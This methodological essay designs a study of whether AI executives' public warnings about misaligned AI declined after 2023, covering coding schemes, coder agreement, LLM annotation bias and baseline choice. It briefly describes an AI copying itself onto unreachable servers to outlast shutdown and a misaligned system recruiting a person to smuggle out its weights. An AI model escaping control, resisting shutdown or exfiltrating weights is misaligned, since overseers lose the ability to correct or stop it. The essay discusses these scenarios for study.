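# Measuring whether AI executives' public talk of misaligned AI declined after 2023

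## The claim that AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the technology they were building might escape human control or end human life. By 2024 some journalists were writing that these executives had moved on from the subject. At the end of that year, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had begun to downplay the idea of extinction by AI. Lovely wrote that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was also changing his public emphasis, even though Lovely considered him more worried than almost anyone else in the industry.

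AI executives have not literally stopped warning about misaligned AI. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei were telling world leaders that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it, as Compton and Lachter (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*. Whether such warnings became less common between 2023 and then still has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on which warnings are counted and how "less common" is defined.

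### What the warnings were about

"AI risk" covers several fears, and an executive can stop warning about one while still warning about another. The fear at issue here is misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. In one of the report's examples, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but this didn't show until the coin was moved.

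Loss of control is an event, whereas misalignment is a trait of a system. Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. Misalignment makes such an event more likely, though in principle a person could also instruct a system to escape its controls. Many people use the term more loosely. One policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events, called loss of control "poorly defined to date". Under a broad definition, even a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules qualifies.

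In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure, while in misalignment it is the AI. They warn that the categories overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help smuggle out its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

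Unlike the other three, extinction is an outcome, and it could happen in more than one way. Someone might use AI to create and spread a disease that kills everyone, or an AI system that nobody can switch off might kill everyone. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) likewise divides doomsday scenarios into those where a superintelligent AI comes to control people and those where a rogue state or criminal uses the AI.

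"Misalignment talk" means public statements that an AI system may itself act against human intentions or escape human control. Misuse talk is about what people may do with AI, and extinction talk is about humanity ending, whether or not the speaker names a cause. These categories need to be kept apart because the underlying risks can move in opposite directions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AI that reliably does what its user wants still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. An executive who thought alignment research was going well could therefore consistently talk less about misalignment and more about misuse, and a single count of "AI doom" remarks would not show that shift.

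### Whose warnings

"AI executives" here means the chief executives, founders and other top officers of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems at the time. Most of the argument concerns four of them. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and had voiced fears about superhuman AI since 2015. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Elon Musk helped launch OpenAI as an early backer and now has a competitor, xAI. He began warning loudly about AI more than a decade ago.

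By contrast, the leaders of the big technology firms have mostly dismissed the danger or not mentioned it. In a companion collection of quotations, Lovely quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella as saying in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.) When an interviewer asked Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he chose "more hysterical". Amazon's Andy Jassy told shareholders in an April 2024 letter that AI would bring astounding benefits, and did not mention extinction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told a reporter in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work. He still dismissed the danger in September 2026, putting the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero,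 as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*.

These men hardly ever issued such warnings, so they cannot have stopped. Averaging them in with Altman and Amodei would dilute any real change, so they need a separate count. Some executives are hard to classify. Musk heads both an AI company and a very large technology firm. Google owns DeepMind, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that the downside of AI is that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's voice-over explains that the control in question concerns disinformation and fake images, though the quotation alone sounds like a warning about misalignment.

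### The warnings of 2023

On 12 January 2023 Altman appeared at a venture-capital event in San Francisco, and someone in the audience asked for his best and worst cases for AI. The best case, he answered, was so good that describing it makes you sound crazy. The worst was "lights out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*, put the phrase in a Fortune headline, and in February a CBS interviewer was already asking Nadella about "lights out for humanity". (Nadella replied that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, and that the thing to do was make sure it didn't.)

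Fortune left out the rest of Altman's answer, which appears in a machine-made transcript, hello-ai-forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023). Altman immediately went on to say that in the short term he worried more about "accidental misuse", in which somebody gets hold of a very powerful system. He added that it was "not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", and that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. He then said that the importance of safety and alignment work was impossible to overstate and that he would like to see much more of it.

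Altman's remarks are an odd example to treat as the peak of misalignment talk. The famous half mentions extinction without giving a cause. His explanation leans towards misuse and criticises the people who worry most about misalignment, and only the last part treats alignment as urgent. At the time, a commenter under *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong complained that Altman had mischaracterised the misalignment concern and was being dismissive, but agreed that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term. The commenter also pointed out that the two are easily confused. If a thief steals a model from OpenAI and runs it recklessly, OpenAI might well call that misuse, even though misalignment is what makes the theft catastrophic.

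The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The dangers it listed included "loss of control of our civilization", propaganda and the automation of jobs. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. The letter was only in small part a warning from the AI industry, though people often remember it as one. Musk signed, as did Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, but executives of the major AI companies did not support it, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). The letter is therefore good evidence of the public mood in which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were speaking, but not of what they said.

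On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the AI researcher Gary Marcus (rush transcript in Hendrix, 2023). He told the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, 2023).

Two weeks later, on 30 May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a much starker warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its chief technology officer Mira Murati, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection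 AI. Nadella, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jassy and Huang are not among the prominent names that the Center displays. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader from Meta had signed.

The sentence mentions extinction but not how AI would cause it. A signer could have had in mind an AI that escapes human control, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or both. The Center's own list of dangers, as reported by the Los Angeles Times, included both AI-designed chemical weapons and synthetic minds that evolve beyond human control. The signatures are therefore plainly warnings about extinction, but counting them as warnings about misalignment requires an assumption about what each signer was thinking. Counting them that way gives 2023 a burst of misalignment warnings from nearly every leading lab on a single day, and later years will look quiet by comparison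 unless somebody organises another such statement.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI can mean that they gave fewer warnings in total, that warnings became a smaller share of everything they said, or that they kept raising the subject in softer terms. People often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

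The first two come apart whenever an executive becomes more famous. Here is an invented one:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public appearances | 20 | 80 |
| Appearances with a misalignment warning | 10 | 16 |
| Rate | 50% | 20% |

This executive gave 60 per cent more warnings in 2025 than in 2023, but the share of appearances that included a warning fell from half to a fifth. The claim is therefore false if it means "fewer statements" and true if it means "a smaller share". The number of warnings is the rate multiplied by the number of appearances. The rate fell to 0.4 of its old level while appearances grew by a factor of 4, and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. With that fall in the rate, the total would have dropped only if appearances had grown by less than a factor of 2.5. An executive who gives fewer interviews but warns at the same rate will issue fewer warnings while putting the same weight on them.

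The count of warnings is the natural measure of how often the public hears a chief executive say that AI may get out of hand. Lovely's complaint was about emphasis, and a better measure of that is the rate, which is warnings divided by all statements, appearances or words in the same sample.

Neither number captures softening. In October 2023 a podcast host asked Amodei for his p(doom), the probability a speaker gives to AI leading to catastrophe. In the exchange that Lovely quotes, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent. In November 2024 another interviewer asked the same thing. Amodei said he had never liked the term, that risks should be measured as they come up, and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". Each interview counts as one appearance in which the subject came up, so a tally of mentions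 would register no change between them, and yet anyone listening would notice one. (How much of the change concerns misalignment is less clear, since the earlier figure also covered misuse, conflict and society's failure to cope.)

Altman's statements are even harder to classify. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A search for the word "extinct" would count this as a warning. The only risk mentioned in his September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, is disruption to jobs. Leaving out misaligned AI can lower the rate of warnings, but it provides no statement to grade for tone.

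All of this applies to a single speaker, but the claim is usually about a group, and a group's average can change even when each member warns at the same rate as before. Suppose one executive gives 20 interviews a year and warns about misalignment in 10 of them, while a second never mentions it. If the second gives 5 interviews in the first year, the group's rate is 10 out of 25, or 40 per cent. If the second gives 60 in a later year, the group's rate falls to 10 out of 80, or 12.5 per cent, although neither executive's own rate has changed. Statisticians call this a composition effect, and it could occur in AI because new companies keep appearing and executives change employers.

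Grouping statements by company can create a false rise in warnings as easily as a false decline. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that self-improving systems could outpace people's ability to steer them. In the same debate Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, called for enforceable rules, and Microsoft was drafting a code to bar its systems from resisting shutdown. Grouped by company, these statements make Meta and Microsoft seem newly concerned about control, but part of that apparent change comes from Suleyman, who had already signed the extinction statement in 2023 while at a different company. Tracking named individuals from year to year avoids this problem but leaves a very small sample.

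## Deciding what counts as misalignment talk

Some warnings are hard to classify. In September 2023, Elon Musk said there was some chance, "above zero", that AI would kill everyone. He was plainly talking about extinction, but he named no cause, he was answering a question, and he added that he thought the chance was low. Careful readers could disagree about whether this counts as misalignment talk. If enough remarks are like it, the decision to include or exclude them determines whether such talk appears to have declined after 2023.

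### What to record about each statement

It helps to record a statement's features separately instead of asking whether it "counts." A statement here is one speaker's continuous answer or passage on one subject. For each statement, a coder (the person or program doing the sorting) fills in four fields.

| Field | Codes | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | misalignment, misuse, both, none | Does the speaker blame the AI system, the people using it, each of these, or neither? |
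| Severity | limited, catastrophic, extinction, unstated | Take the worst outcome in the speaker's own words |
| Stance | asserts, acknowledges, minimises, denies | Does the speaker press the danger, grant that it is possible, shrink it, or reject it? |
| Prompting | prompted, volunteered, unclear | Did a question bring up the danger first? |

Most of the difficulty in classifying a statement lies in deciding what cause of harm it describes. Besides misuse and misalignment, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a class of "systemic" risks, which emerge from interactions between complex systems. Warnings about mass unemployment probably fit best there. In this report they are coded as "none", so they don't count as misalignment talk but stay in the total used to calculate its share. Statements that mix misuse and misalignment, such as Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent estimate of catastrophe, are coded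 as "both".

Severity needs its own field because it doesn't follow from the cause. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that losing control of an AI would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for comparison, have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

Coders should go by what the speaker said on that occasion and ignore what they know of the speaker's views. Otherwise they would count a vague sentence from Amodei as a misalignment warning but not the same sentence from Jensen Huang, and the results would reflect the two men's reputations rather than what they said.

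### Narrow and broad definitions

The definition of misalignment talk used so far is narrow. It includes a remark only if the speaker presents the AI itself as the danger. A broad definition also includes remarks about extinction that give no cause, and perhaps any remark about humans no longer being in charge.

There is a decent case for the broad definition. Executives don't talk like alignment researchers, and "lights out for all of us" probably made most listeners think of AI acting on its own rather than terrorists using it. The 2025 safety report lists loss of control "among the concerns" that led the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign the extinction statement of May 2023. Loss of control is itself a broad idea, which in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers both AI systems actively undermining control and people passively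 giving it away. The Future of Life Institute's list of leaders' statements includes Musk's 2025 prediction that "long-term, AI's gonna be in charge". That prediction doesn't involve AI rebelling, so it is a borderline case at best under the narrow definition.

However, each signer's own concern is still unknown, and a broad count would hide a shift from misalignment to misuse. The narrow definition is the better main measure for a claim about misaligned AI. But a coder who has filled in all four fields should also produce the broad total, because a decline that appears under only one definition is a much weaker finding.

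### Six remarks from 2023

Nadella's "runaway AI" answer to CBS in February 2023 shows how much the coding can depend on the interviewer's question. Asked about "lights out for humanity", he granted that runaway AI would be a real problem if it happened, and added that developers should start with uses in which humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. Fortune (2023), reporting on the interview, described a runaway state as one in which AI passes human intelligence and dominates its creators. Nadella's remedy fits that definition, so the cause is coded as misalignment. The stance is "acknowledges" because he said "if". The severity is "unstated" because only the interviewer mentioned humanity's end. Counting the interviewer's words would let an alarmist interviewer raise the severity of anybody's answers. The remark was prompted, but a coder working from CBS News' *Microsoft CEO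 Satya Nadella on challenging Google with the help of AI* wouldn't know it, because the article leaves out the question.

That answer and his June remark to WIRED that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" are poor evidence that Nadella's view of runaway AI changed in the four months between them. As Lovely quotes the WIRED exchange, the interviewer had asked whether Nadella agreed with Sam Altman that superintelligence would happen. Nadella replied that he cared more about the benefits, recalled that the industrial revolution had reached the places where he grew up only much later, and looked forward to abundance for 8 billion people. He was talking about whether AGI would arrive, and neither he nor the interviewer mentioned control. The cause is therefore "none" and the stance "minimises". Nadella volunteered the reassurance, since the question mentioned no danger.

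Eric Schmidt ran Google until 2011, so he belongs in a separate count from current AI executives. In May 2023 he told a Wall Street Journal conference that his concern with AI was "actually existential", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt says AI poses an 'existential risk'* (2023). This counts as an assertion of catastrophic misuse, not of misalignment or extinction. Schmidt defined existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which falls short of extinction, and his examples were AI systems that find unknown security holes in software or discover new kinds of biology. He said the aim was to ensure that such systems "are not misused by evil people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence poses ‘existential risk’ and could kill many people*. At a later Harvard forum, however, he described a scenario in which an AI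 system "could decide on its own to launch a war". That is misalignment talk, which a coder would miss by classifying Schmidt only once, under misuse.

Huang gets two opposite codes from one magazine article, Stephen Witt's November 2023 New Yorker profile, which Lovely excerpts. Over breakfast, when Witt challenged his comparison of AI to a microwave oven, Huang answered that he had never once worried about the technology. This counts as a denial with no cause named. But when an audience member asked him about the risks of AI, Huang described "doomsday A.I.s" that jump out of the computer, learn by themselves and start making their own decisions, "including pressing buttons of all kinds". He then said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. The cause is clearly misalignment, but the stance is harder to code because someone can describe a danger without believing in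 it. "Acknowledges" seems right because Huang proposed a safeguard, but a second coder would be more likely to dispute this code than any other here.

That leaves Musk, who counts as an AI executive because he had announced xAI two months before. As he left a closed meeting with senators, a Fox Business reporter yelled, "Is AI going to kill us all?" He said he hoped not and then gave his "above zero" answer, according to Mediaite's *‘Is AI Going To Kill Us All?!’* (2023). The severity is extinction, the stance is "acknowledges" and the cause is "none". The cause is not misalignment because saying that AI will kill us doesn't imply that the AI would decide to, just as saying that guns kill doesn't imply that guns decide to. Fortune (2023) quoted the line as an example of Musk's habit of speaking in existential terms, which makes it sound volunteered. The Future of Life Institute records it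 as something he told the senators. Unless he said it twice, these are three records of one remark, and a coder should count it once, from the fullest version.

| Remark | Cause | Severity | Stance | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella, February: runaway AI | misalignment | unstated | acknowledges | prompted |
| Schmidt, May: "existential risk" | misuse | catastrophic | asserts | unclear |
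| Nadella, June: "not at all worried" | none | unstated | minimises | volunteered |
| Musk, September: "above zero" | none | extinction | acknowledges | prompted |
| Huang, November: "doomsday A.I.s" | misalignment | catastrophic | acknowledges | prompted |
| Huang, November: never worried | none | unstated | denies | prompted |

Under the narrow definition, two of the six remarks are warnings about misalignment. Adding the causeless extinction remark makes three. Adding the denial and the reassurance as well makes five, and somebody counting every mention of AI danger would get six. Both of the narrow cases come from leaders of large technology firms, so for AI executives alone the count is either zero or one, depending on what one does with Musk. (These are deliberately awkward cases, and their proportions say nothing about 2023 as a whole.)

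Over several years, the choice can reverse the result. Here are invented totals for a group of speakers:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, asserted or acknowledged | 10 | 12 |
| Extinction with no cause named | 20 | 4 |
| Denials | 5 | 19 |

Misalignment warnings rose by a fifth between the two years. If remarks that name no cause are included, the total falls by nearly half, from 30 to 16. If denials are included as well, the total is 35 in both years. Denials are the most misleading addition, because people tend to deny a danger when others are talking about it. In July 2026 Huang told the news site Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026)). A search for "end of humanity" would count that remark with the warnings he was answering.

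### How far two coders agree

Suppose two coders separately decide whether each of the same 100 statements is misalignment talk. Both say yes to 15 and both say no to 75. The first coder alone says yes to 5, and the second alone says yes to the other 5. Their 90 per cent agreement overstates how reliable their coding is, because most of the statements are easy noes, and two people labelling at random would also agree on many of them.

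Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of statements on which the coders agree, here 0.90. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that Pe is calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding the products. Each coder says yes to 20 statements and no to 80, so Pe = (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.68. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69, which means the coders' agreement is a little over two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

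Whether 0.69 is good enough is partly a matter of judgment. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, used two published scales. A score of 0.69 would be "substantial" on one but only "moderate" on the other, which is stricter.

Kappa also falls when the thing being coded becomes rare, which is a bigger problem for a study of decline. If the coders still split on 10 cases but agree on only 3 yeses and 87 noes, they still agree on 90 per cent, but Pe rises to about 0.85 and kappa drops to about 0.32. This happens with real data too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies. In four of them, fewer than 14 per cent of the labels were positive. The coders agreed on more than 85 per cent of those texts, but Krippendorff's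 alpha, a measure related to kappa, was below 0.45. So if misalignment talk did become rarer, kappa would probably be lower in the later years even if the coders were just as careful. It is better to publish the raw agreements and splits for each year alongside kappa.

The result can also include the split cases as a range. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the rate twice, counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If the 10 splits above are the ambiguous texts, the rate of misalignment talk is between 15 and 25 per cent. If a later year has 8 clear yeses and 10 splits in 100 statements, its range is 8 to 18 per cent. The clear cases have almost halved, but the ranges overlap, so the whole decline could come from how the ambiguous statements were classified.

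### Keyword lists, people and language models

A keyword list is easy to apply, and anyone who reruns it will get the same answer, but it does badly on the remarks above. A list with "existential", "extinction" and "align" would pick up Schmidt's remark, which was about misuse, and miss both Musk's and the one about "doomsday A.I.s". In the full transcript of Nadella's CBS interview, his answer about runaway AI mentions "alignment" only as a subject he is putting off, and CBS's article replaces that phrase with an ellipsis. Applied to the article, the list would miss his remark about losing control and instead match a sentence in which he says that AI has to "get aligned with human preferences" and that this is why Microsoft wants to launch its product.

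Human coders understand such sentences but sometimes interpret them differently. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, three political scientists coded 100 texts per task without discussing hard cases. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to slightly below zero, no better than chance, for "emotive rhetoric". Rewriting the codebook (the written rules for coders) for one task, with sharper definitions and guidance for mixed cases, raised alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. That was a single task, but the result is a good reason to decide before coding what "runaway" means and how to treat statements containing "if".

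Language models can now do this work at about the level of those coders. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same codebooks. On the tasks where people agreed relatively well, with an average alpha of 0.61, every model but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the human coders. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that the texts or the rules were ambiguous. The human coders had no training or practice round, though, and Nakamura and colleagues note that a trained team would probably have done better.

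On subjects close to this one, the results depend heavily on the categories. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), GPT-4o sorted the harms that news stories attribute to AI into seven types of risk, and scored 0.90 against hand-coded examples on F1, a measure that penalises both false hits and misses and has a maximum of 1. With a different set of categories, the model in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) managed only 0.60, and the researchers dropped the categories it handled worst. ("Existential risks" survived.)

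A model can score well on individual texts and still lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts from 37 social science tasks, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, typically about a difference between two groups. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time. A researcher could reverse the direction of a real difference in 68 per cent of cases by choosing among models and rewordings of the instructions. These models were older than most of those Nakamura and colleagues used, and the study treats human labels as the truth, which Nakamura and colleagues dispute. Neither point removes the danger, which comes from errors being spread unevenly across the groups compared. Suppose there are 100 statements from each of two years, with 20 misalignment warnings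 in each year. A model labels the first year perfectly but misses 5 warnings in the second because the executives have taken up new phrases. Its labels are correct for 97.5 per cent of the statements, yet they show a false drop of a quarter in the number of warnings.

How models code the cause also needs checking. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and almost all chose loss of control. This was a test of the models' opinions, not their coding, but a model that gives that answer might well read misalignment into a remark like Musk's. Its instructions should therefore state explicitly that "none" is the right code when the speaker gives no cause.

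Many published studies skip such precautions. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 measurement tasks that researchers had given to language models in 27 papers from leading journals. For 29 of the tasks, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase, and for 8 they reported no validation at all. When they compared the model's labels with a trusted set, they often used plain percentage agreement, which overstates the model's performance because, unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

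For a handful of executives, people can probably code every statement themselves. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone often protected better against false positives than a much larger set of model labels. Models are more useful for searching thousands of hours of transcripts for candidate passages and flagging those on which several models disagree. A researcher who lets a model assign the final codes should settle on the model and the instructions before seeing any results, and check a random sample from each year by hand.

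### Hiding the speaker and the date

Coders can read a sentence differently when they know who said it. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten people 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and attached party names at random. Coders were more likely to judge a statement favourable to immigration when it carried the Greens' name. Mainstream parties' names had no effect, and coders seemed to rely on party names mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

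Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with four language models and found a stronger effect. In comparable calculations, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and by about 46 for the models, and the models reacted to the mainstream parties too. Those models are now old, but a later experiment points the same way. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed closely when they judged statements without a source, but that the agreement broke down once a source was attached. Names like "Huang" and "Amodei" are at least as suggestive as the name of an Austrian party, so they could also bias a model's labels.

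The date matters even more here, because the study measures change over time. A coder who has read that executives went quiet after 2023 may interpret an ambiguous remark from 2025 as a softened one, and so produce the very decline under test. Models pose a further problem because their training data can cover later events. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to assess Boeing's risks using only the company's 2018 filings but may draw on the later 737 MAX scandal. It cites earlier work in which telling models to ignore later events did not fully solve the problem.

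Someone other than the coders should remove names, companies, products and dates, then shuffle the passages so that the years are mixed. The interviewer's question has to stay, because coders need it to judge whether the remark was prompted. Numbers that coders need for grading should stay too. The masking instructions in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) replace every number and percentage with a placeholder, which would remove an estimate such as "10 to 25 per cent" and leave coders nothing to grade.

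Masking will not hide every speaker's identity. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how AI agents with web search identify anonymous speakers, found that the clues often lie in ordinary phrasing, such as a job description next to a project, rather than in names that software can remove. Coders who followed the news in 2023 will also recognise remarks such as "lights out for all of us", however they are masked. Coders can flag the remarks they recognise so that the analyst can check whether the result holds without them.

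## Choosing a baseline: what executives said before ChatGPT

Coding gives a level of misalignment talk for each year, so any measured decline depends on the first year chosen as much as on the last. The claim that executives stopped warning starts from 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The pause letter, Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement all came within about ten weeks in spring 2023. If that year was an exception, a later decline might only mean that executives returned to their usual level of such talk.

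### Why a comparison that starts at a peak tends to find a fall

Suppose an executive's habits never change, and on average 20 per cent of their appearances include a misalignment warning. The yearly figure will still vary with the news, the invitations they receive and luck. If the yearly figures are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 29 per cent. A later year will on average be back at 20 per cent. Anyone who used the highest year as the baseline would therefore usually find that warnings had fallen by nearly a third, an effect called regression to the mean.

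Even with no trend, a later year is also very likely to fall below the highest of the ten earlier years. Each of the eleven years has the same chance of being the highest, so there will appear to be a decline ten times in eleven.

Here is an invented series for one executive, showing the percentage of appearances that included a misalignment warning:

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
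|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 50 | 22 | 20 |

The 2025 figure is 60 per cent lower than the 2023 figure and a third lower than the 2015 figure, but it is twice the 2019 figure and slightly above the 2015–2022 average of 18 per cent. A writer could therefore accurately report either a fall or a rise, depending on the baseline.

In practice a loud year partly carries over into later ones. If r is the correlation between the two years and the yearly spread stays the same, then

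expected later level = average + r × (peak − average)

If nothing carries over (r = 0), the series above should return to 18 per cent. If r is 0.3, the expected level is 18 + 0.3 × 32, or about 28. The actual figure of 20 lies between the two, so the fall from 50 needs no special explanation, though a fall to 5 would. The formula requires an average from years other than 2023, but the early years are the hardest to measure.

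A decline after 2023 can be real even if it is regression to the mean. If 2023 looks high only because the sample happened to include the most alarming interviews, the decline is an illusion. But if the hearing and the extinction statement led executives to warn more that year, they did warn less afterwards, though it would be misleading to say they "went quiet".

The choice of baseline year also changes the result in real data. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles from OpenAI's website. "Alignment" appeared 5 times in 2019, 57 times in 2022, 37 times in 2023 and 40 times in 2024. The 2024 count is 30 per cent below that of 2022, the highest of these four years, but slightly above 2023 and eight times the 2019 count. These counts are a poor guide to how often executives gave warnings, because they are raw totals for one word on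 a company's website, and the word also appears in technical phrases such as "deliberative alignment".

### Early warnings, 2011 to 2015

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was talking plainly about misaligned AI and giving a p(doom) in 2011, twelve years before a podcast host asked Amodei for his. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* reports that Legg answered a set of questions for the forum LessWrong that year, a year after DeepMind was formed. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that this depended on definitions, and that for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI the answer was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and thought that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

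Musk's warnings became famous in 2014. In June he told CNBC that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome" in AI, and in August he tweeted that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that on 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon that the summoner wrongly expects to control. Because of the demon comparison, these remarks count as misalignment talk even under the narrow definition. The tweet was volunteered, but the October remarks answered an audience question that the article doesn't give, so their prompting is "unclear".

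The clearest early example is Altman's February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that AI need not be evil to do so, and that more probably it "simply doesn't care about us much either way". He argued that most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and that an AI with a goal such as self-preservation could clearly benefit from there being no people. He compared this indifference to ours towards bacteria when we wash our hands. He added that programs often meet the target they were set in ways nobody predicted, and that progress might look slow and then "go vertical".

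A coder would find all four fields easy to fill in: the cause is misalignment, the severity is extinction, Altman asserts the danger, and he does so unprompted. His "lights out" answer of January 2023 was less explicit about how AI might kill people.

Altman's other well-known line from that year is much harder to code. At an Airbnb conference in June 2015, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (2015) reported the remark under the growing AI market, among his thoughts on coal plants and a financial bubble. He named no cause, and Shin (2023), in the Fortune article *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged the line to be at least partly a joke. But in the same interview he said that if he were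 Barack Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, as Galef (2015) noted in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*. The line counts as extinction talk, but it could count as misalignment talk only under the broad definition.

Musk's and Altman's early remarks are a problematic baseline for AI executives because neither man was one at the time. In 2014 Musk ran a rocket company and a car company and had put money into an AI start-up called Vicarious. Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. A study that selects speakers by job title would leave out two of the most quoted early warnings and keep Legg's. Following individuals keeps all of them, but it compares a man warning about other people's technology with the same man talking about his own product. That still seems better to me than dropping the warnings, provided the study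 records the change of job.

### What Altman, Hassabis and Amodei said from 2016 to 2022

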